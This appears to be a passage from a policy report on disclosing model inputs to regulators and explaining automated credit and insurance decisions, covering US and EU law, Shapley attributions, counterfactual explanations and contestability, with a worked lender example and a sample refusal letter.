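The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2022 guidance, revised in January 2026, that software exempt from regulation as a medical device identify the medical information it requires, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For AI that counts as a device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers describe the model's inputs and any steps users must take to prepare them. Neither document is binding.

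Since January 2025, a 2024 rule from the US health department has required developers of certified electronic health records to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including details of the tools' development and input features. At a minimum, developers must disclose whether a tool uses inputs such as race, language, sex or date of birth.

That minimum helps find possible discrimination, but it doesn't mention clinical inputs such as antibiotic orders. A hospital could have received every required item for the first Epic sepsis model without learning that the model relied partly on doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Hospitals that want a full list of inputs would be wise to ask for it in their contracts.

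### Trade secrets

Firms argue that publishing these exhibits would let competitors copy expensive work. It might also let customers manipulate the model. If applicants knew that the lender checks whether unsecured debts exceed €20,000, someone with a low income and €20,500 of such debt could repay €1,000 and lower their predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.15, though their finances would hardly have changed.

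Regulators have largely accepted the argument about copying. The NAIC assumes that many items in a filing are confidential and warns against sharing proprietary material unless clearly necessary. Only regulators can see the reports from its review service. New York exempts filed scoring models from public-records laws and makes them inadmissible in legal actions, although the regulator can use them in its own enforcement proceedings. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets, but they can inspect a high-risk system's documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, its source code.

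Under strict confidentiality, the regulator may be the only outsider who checks the model. In New York, a customer who suspects discrimination can't use the filing in court. The Rotterdam case shows what outsiders can find once they have a model to test.

A reasonable compromise is to publish each input and the direction of its effect, and give the exact formula and thresholds only to the regulator. The NAIC already asks insurers for a plain-language list of every characteristic that affects a premium. Publishing such a list would let customers and researchers notice a questionable input without letting a competitor rebuild the model.

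### False reassurance

A more basic objection is that an accurate exhibit can still mislead. The second lender's formula, g, raises the predicted risk of people who have recently moved. To hide this, the lender could file a ranking based on conditional permutation. The recent move would score zero, as income does in f, and debt would be the only input with a positive score. The regulator could approve the model without realizing that it penalizes people who have recently moved.

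NAIC asks for the method to be stated, but this helps only if the reviewer knows the method's weaknesses. Requiring two methods that treat correlated inputs differently would be safer. In g, ordinary permutation would give the recent move a score of 0.025, which would alert the reviewer.

Even an accurate ranking can distract the regulator from the decision they have to make. If it shows that a model relies heavily on income, as both the firm and the reviewer expected, the model may seem sound even though the ranking doesn't settle whether that reliance is fair to recent movers. Regulators need standards for judging this, and the participant at the NAIC meeting said those standards were missing.

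### The burden on small firms

The NAIC estimates that insurers' internal records should already contain more than half of the information in its appendix. About a quarter requires minimal analysis, and another quarter requires deeper work. The cost depends more on the model than on the number of customers. If a complete set of exhibits cost $100,000, that would be 5 cents per policy for an insurer with two million policies, but $5 per policy for one with 20,000.

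Insurers have raised similar objections to the newer AI tool. In comments collected in the NAIC draft, a life insurers' association suggested deleting the exhibit on data types. A member of another trade group said it might not be able to provide the details for systems it licenses from vendors. Others pointed out that the developers of foundation models, the large models that many products depend on, do not reveal where their training data came from.

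A firm that can't trace a model's training data can still list the inputs it sends to the model and test how they affect its predictions. That is the information a regulator needs most to judge how the firm uses the model.

Some rules already reduce the burden. New York lets a vendor file one model on behalf of several insurers, and the AI Act allows small companies to submit simplified technical documentation. The $30 billion threshold in the US banking guidance is cruder, because a refused applicant suffers the same harm whatever the size of the bank. It makes more sense to match the number of exhibits to the possible harm, and to ask even the smallest firm for a data dictionary and a few direct tests of its critical inputs.

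### Other safeguards, or simpler models

Some of the most accurate models are too complex to explain well. In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators accept limited explainability in return for better performance, provided the institution has adequate safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, regulators could restrict the models to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for the result.

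Whether other safeguards can make up for limited explanations depends on the type of error. A capital floor limits the damage if a model underestimates losses, whatever input caused the mistake, but it doesn't help an applicant rejected because of a proxy for ethnicity. Human oversight may not help the applicant either, because an employee who doesn't know which inputs affected the score has little basis for overruling it. Regulators should therefore require safeguards against the specific harm that better explanations would have helped to prevent.

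The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, firms should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simplified explanation must be wrong about some cases, since one that always matched the model would be just as complex. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate on tabular data. The NAIC takes a mild version of this position in its appendix, where it prefers a model with fewer trees if its error is similar.

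Anyone can read the four numbers in the lender's formula, so disputes about baselines and Shapley values would hardly matter to a regulator who had it. But the formula doesn't show that low income identifies every recent mover. Simple models are also a poor substitute for neural networks in tasks such as reading X-rays or answering questions in ordinary language.

For credit and insurance, regulators could require firms to also build a simple model and report how much accuracy they would lose by using it instead. If the complex model were only slightly more accurate, the firm would have to explain why the gain justified making its decisions harder to check. This would cost less than banning complex models.

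### A specimen exhibit

The lender could present its critical inputs to a regulator on a single page. The exhibit below assumes that the lender tested formula f on 1,000 applicants and that the scores in this sample equal those for the whole population.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Formula f, version 1.0; probability of default |
| Test cases | 1,000 applicants with known outcomes, none of them used to develop the model |
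| Main method | Permutation importance: the rise in squared error after shuffling one input, averaged over 50 shuffles |
| Baseline | Replacement values come from the same 1,000 applicants; the error before shuffling is 0.146 |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases |
| Ranking | Debt scores 0.011 higher than income (interval 0.003 to 0.019) |
| Sample record | Low income, high debt, recent move: 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
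| Not tested | Whether low income causes default; whether its use is fair to recent movers |

| Result | Low income (L) | High debt (D) | Recent move (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.025 (0.019 to 0.031) | 0.036 (0.029 to 0.043) | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.036 (0.029 to 0.043) | 0 |
| Average prediction without and with the input | 0.125 and 0.325 | 0.10 and 0.35 | 0.225 and 0.225 |
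| Range of effects on individual applicants | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0 |
| Correlation with other inputs | 1 with M | None | 1 with L |
| Rationale | Leaves less money for repayments | Other lenders also need repaying | Recorded, but not in the formula |

The intervals for income and debt overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is entirely above zero, so the lender can justify ranking debt first. Because L and M are perfectly correlated, the regulator has reason to submit one invented applicant, with low income and high debt but no recent move, to confirm that the live system uses f and not g.

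## Telling affected people which inputs decided their case

A refused applicant may want to check the lender's figures, argue that the decision was wrong, or find out how to get a loan next time. Information that helps with one of these may be useless for another, and US and EU law require different information. To compare the options, suppose the lender in the credit example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.40. It would refuse only applicants with both low income and high debt, whose risk is 0.50.

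### Principal reasons in US credit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

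According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to factors the lender scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason even if the applicant might find it strange. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The law firm Krieg DeVault explains that under the first, from 2022, lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. Under the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample form if the reasons they ticked didn't accurately and specifically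 describe why they had refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its page *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so with a complex model.

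The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons given for a refusal. The rule removes the "effects test", or disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC, a consumer law centre, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that removing the effects test contradicts 50 years of consistent authority.

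That change makes the notice of reasons more important but also shows its limits. Suppose recent movers were a protected group. The lender would refuse half of them and nobody else, because every recent mover has low income. Each refused mover would receive an accurate notice citing income and debt, but could not learn from it that the lender refuses only movers.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

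The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

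An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the formula, her own data, the value assigned to each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be sufficient.

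The Court linked this right to the right to contest a decision based solely on automated processing. People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. They can also check their personal data under the general right of access. The agency therefore had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, including why that result differed from the one it had given CK.

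A firm that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. Disclosure to the authority or court also helps with verification, since CK could not tell whether a simple explanation was true, but an authority with the underlying information could.

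### Two newer European rights

When a decision about someone is based on the output of a high-risk AI system, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can let them ask the organization using the system to explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness, but the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and the proposed delay to the high-risk rules could affect when people can use it.

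The revised Consumer Credit Directive is more specific about loans. Its provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). If a creditworthiness assessment involves even partly automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision.

None of these laws specifies an attribution method. A US lender can comply by giving a short list of factors, while a European lender has to explain how it used the person's data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older warning by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything.

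### From attributions to reasons

To turn Shapley values into reasons, a lender can choose a baseline, rank the inputs that raised the applicant's risk, combine those that measure the same thing, and then describe the highest-ranked groups in plain words.

The commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one baseline. It was written for scorecards, which add up points for each factor. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. In the credit model, these comparisons lead to different notices:

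| Comparison group | Average risk | Low income | High debt | Reasons in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.15 | Debt, income |
| All approved applicants | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.20 | Debt, income |
| Approved applicants closest to the limit | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | Income |
| Approved applicants with low income | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | Debt |

The approved applicants closest to the limit all have high debt, so debt can't explain why the lender approved them and refused this applicant. Each row correctly describes a difference between two groups. But an applicant who received only the third row's reason might not realize that paying off debts would also have been enough. The lender should choose one comparison group for all applicants in advance, so it can't pick the most convenient reason for each refusal.

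The lender should also fill in absent inputs by replacement, because matching could cause the notice to list the recent move even though the formula doesn't use it.

Grouping can change the reasons as much as the baseline does. Suppose another lender's model gives these contributions to an applicant's risk:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.070 |
| Short credit history | 0.060 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.050 |
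| Time in current job | 0.045 |
| Card balances | 0.040 |
| Personal loans | 0.040 |
| Car loan | 0.030 |

A notice listing the top four inputs would omit debt, although the three kinds of debt add up to 0.110, more than any other reason. Groups can also be too broad. If missed payments add 0.08 and a long credit history subtracts 0.06, a combined "credit record" group adds only 0.02, and the notice could leave out the missed payments.

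The final wording needs to be specific enough for the applicant to check. "Unsecured debts of €24,000" is better than "credit obligations", because someone who owes €14,000 will notice the mistake. Under the second lender's formula, g, the notice must mention the recent move, and citing income instead would be false.

### What "40% impact" tells a customer

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests wording for a similar letter. Its sample explanation, based on Shapley values, attributes a customer's premium primarily to driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%).

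The percentages don't tell the customer whether each factor raised or lowered the premium. Suppose the average premium is €800, and that the insurer calculates each percentage from the size of a Shapley value, ignoring its sign. Three customers could then receive exactly the same sentence:

| Customer | Driving history | Vehicle | Location | Other | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +€200 | +€150 | +€100 | +€50 | €1,300 |
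| B | +€200 | +€150 | −€100 | +€50 | €1,100 |
| C | −€200 | −€150 | −€100 | −€50 | €300 |

Location saves B €100, but B might consider moving after reading that it has a "20% impact". Driving history accounts for only €200 of the gap between A's premium and the average, but A might expect a clean driving record to cut the premium by 40%, or €520. A wouldn't necessarily save even €200, because a Shapley value is an input's share of the gap, not the effect of changing that input.

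The insurer could instead tell B that, compared with the average premium of €800, driving history adds €200, the vehicle adds €150, location subtracts €100 and everything else adds €50. If B wants to know what to do about the premium, the insurer should also run the model without B's last accident and report the new premium.

IAIS does warn that these tools have technical limitations, which insurers should consider and document. It also recommends plain language for consumers and more technical information for auditors and supervisors. But the sample wording shows that plain language isn't enough if the numbers aren't explained.

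### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids attributions altogether by describing a change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach for automated decisions in 2017. If x is the applicant's record and x′ an altered copy, the software solves this problem:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.40

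For the refused applicant, removing the high debt lowers the risk to 0.15, and removing the low income lowers it to 0.20. Either change alone is enough for approval. Making both lowers the risk to 0.05 but requires a larger change, and removing the recent move leaves it at 0.50. The lender can give the applicant two useful counterfactuals, one for debt and one for income.

A notice that only lists debt and income as the reasons is less clear, because the applicant might think that both have to change. The attributions don't show whether this is true, because the Shapley values would be the same with a limit of 0.10, and the applicant would then have to change both.

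The software needs a definition of cost. Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each input by a measure of how much that input typically varies, the median absolute deviation (MAD):

cost = sum over inputs i of |x(i) − x′(i)| / MAD(i)

Suppose a model that uses exact figures would approve an applicant if they earned €6,000 more or owed €5,000 less. If the MAD is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 0.75 and 1.25, so the software recommends the higher income. If it measured both changes in euros, it would recommend the lower debt. Neither calculation shows which change this applicant would find easier. A counterfactual doesn't need a baseline, but the choice of distance measure can affect the explanation much as the choice of baseline does in other methods, so it is safer to offer several counterfactuals.

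### Changes that people can't make or that don't help

Some counterfactuals are true but useless as advice, such as telling an applicant to be three years younger. The software can rule out changes to inputs like age and allow others to change in only one direction. For example, a past bankruptcy can get older, but the applicant can't remove it. If no permitted change would bring the risk below the limit, the lender should say so.

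Inputs also affect one another. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who recommend actions and calculate their further effects instead of changing inputs in isolation. Suppose the refused applicant takes a better-paid job in another city. Under formula f, the risk falls to 0.20 because income is no longer low, but under g it stays at 0.50 because the applicant has just moved. Advice to "earn more" could therefore fail under g if the applicant moves to follow it.

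A change can also lower the model's estimate of risk without making repayment more likely. For example, a customer who persuaded the card company not to send reminders would be rated safer but would be just as likely to default.

The same could happen with debt. Suppose 100 refused applicants pay off their recorded debts by borrowing from relatives, whom they must repay. The model would now predict 15 defaults, but if their real finances were unchanged, about 50 would default. The lender would lose money and might then tighten its rules, so later applicants who followed the same advice could still be refused.

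*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines recourse as a change in both the decision and the real outcome. By that standard, the lender needs evidence of what causes default, which it can't get from the model. It could follow up with applicants who took its advice, although people who manage to reduce their debts may differ in other ways from those who don't.

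### Do explanation tools work in practice?

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organization, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on simple and complex models that predict credit card default. To check the reasons for a refusal, they changed the inputs that a tool had identified and measured how much the predicted risk fell. Some tools reliably found inputs that affected the prediction, but none performed best on every test.

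This kind of test can show that a reason is faithful to the model, but not that an applicant can use it. In an online experiment, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority studied whether people could use explanations of credit decisions. Participants saw decisions made with the help of an algorithm, along with different kinds of explanation, and judged whether the decisions contained errors. The explanations significantly affected their judgements, but whether they helped depended on the type of error, in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

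One possible reason is that people focus on the inputs an explanation mentions. This helps if one of those inputs is wrong, but could distract them from an error elsewhere. Such experiments also need to count unjustified challenges, because someone who disputes every refusal will catch every wrongful one without understanding the explanation.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

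Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods can't give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. They distinguish between a lender misjudging the risk implied by an applicant's true information and a lender judging that risk correctly but being wrong about whether that applicant would repay. The refused applicant in the credit example has a true risk of 0.50, so the refusal follows the lender's policy. Half of such applicants would have repaid, but no attribution can identify which ones.

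Their main argument concerns the first kind of error. Suppose a person's true chance of repaying equals a single input x, between 0 and 1, and a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is above 0.5. The lender's faulty model predicts 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. The model predicts 0.40 for someone with x = 0.20, so the lender refuses the loan. If x had been 0.26, the prediction would have been 0.52 and the lender would have approved the loan.

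The applicant might object that two such similar people should get the same decision. They should, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But the true chances are 0.20 and 0.26, so the lender should have refused both, and the mistake was approving the other person.

LIME has a similar limitation. For someone with x = 0.60, it would correctly show that the predicted chance of repayment falls as x rises, when it should increase. The model is clearly faulty, but it predicts 0.80 for this person and correctly approves the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues consider Shapley values even less suitable, at least in a version designed around counterfactuals, because they depend heavily on predictions for cases far from the person's own.

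The argument is sound, but it concerns only whether the model predicts correctly from accurate inputs, and deliberately sets aside ethical objections. If a lender would have approved an applicant had only their ethnicity been different, that counterfactual is strong grounds for a complaint, however accurate the prediction. Huang and Grote give the example of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. A counterfactual could have shown that the test result changed the decision, but he would still have had to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness didn't affect his ability to do the job.

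The standard of proof also matters. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that warrants reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote require only enough to trigger a review. An explanation can meet the lower standard more easily. For example, if the lender cites debts of €24,000 but the applicant owes €14,000, the explanation reveals an error the applicant can prove.

Even so, the applicant may never see the explanation they need. Huang and Grote point out that a firm can choose among many true counterfactuals and leave out an embarrassing one. Testing every combination of inputs that shouldn't matter takes a lot of work, since three such inputs have seven combinations and ten have 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from case workers who know the law and the model.

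The limit is partly to protect privacy, because answers can reveal sensitive information, and partly to prevent people from reconstructing the model with enough queries. Four queries would be enough to recover the lender's whole formula. Reconstructing a real model takes many more, but applicants could pool the answers they receive.

### Evidence that could change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The simplest is an error in the person's data. If the lender trusts its model, it should accept the decision the model gives with the correct data. Applicants need to see their whole record, because the error may be in an input the explanation leaves out.

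The second is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them approve the applicant. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. That is a good reason for a human review, though it doesn't prove that the lender should approve the loan. Agreement is less informative, since all 100 models could share the same mistake.

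The third is relevant information that the model didn't use. An applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, which the model can't take into account. The applicant then has to persuade an employee that the new information changes the risk enough to matter. A review is of little use to this applicant if the lender doesn't let its staff consider such evidence.

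Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence. That is an interpretation, and the Court of Justice did not require lenders to train extra models or answer unlimited queries. But a lender could provide much of what an applicant needs in a short letter:

> We refused your application because our model estimated your risk of default at 50%, and our limit is 40%. The model based this estimate on your income of €1,450 a month, which we classify as low, and your unsecured debts of €24,000, which we classify as high. If your debts had been €20,000 or less, the estimate would have been 15%. If your income had been above our low-income threshold, it would have been 20%. Either difference would have been enough for approval. We can't promise to approve a future application, because our model or limit may change. If any of these figures are wrong,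 or you have other evidence that you can repay the loan, you can send us the corrections or evidence, and an employee with the authority to change the decision will review your case. You can also ask for a copy of all the data we hold about you.
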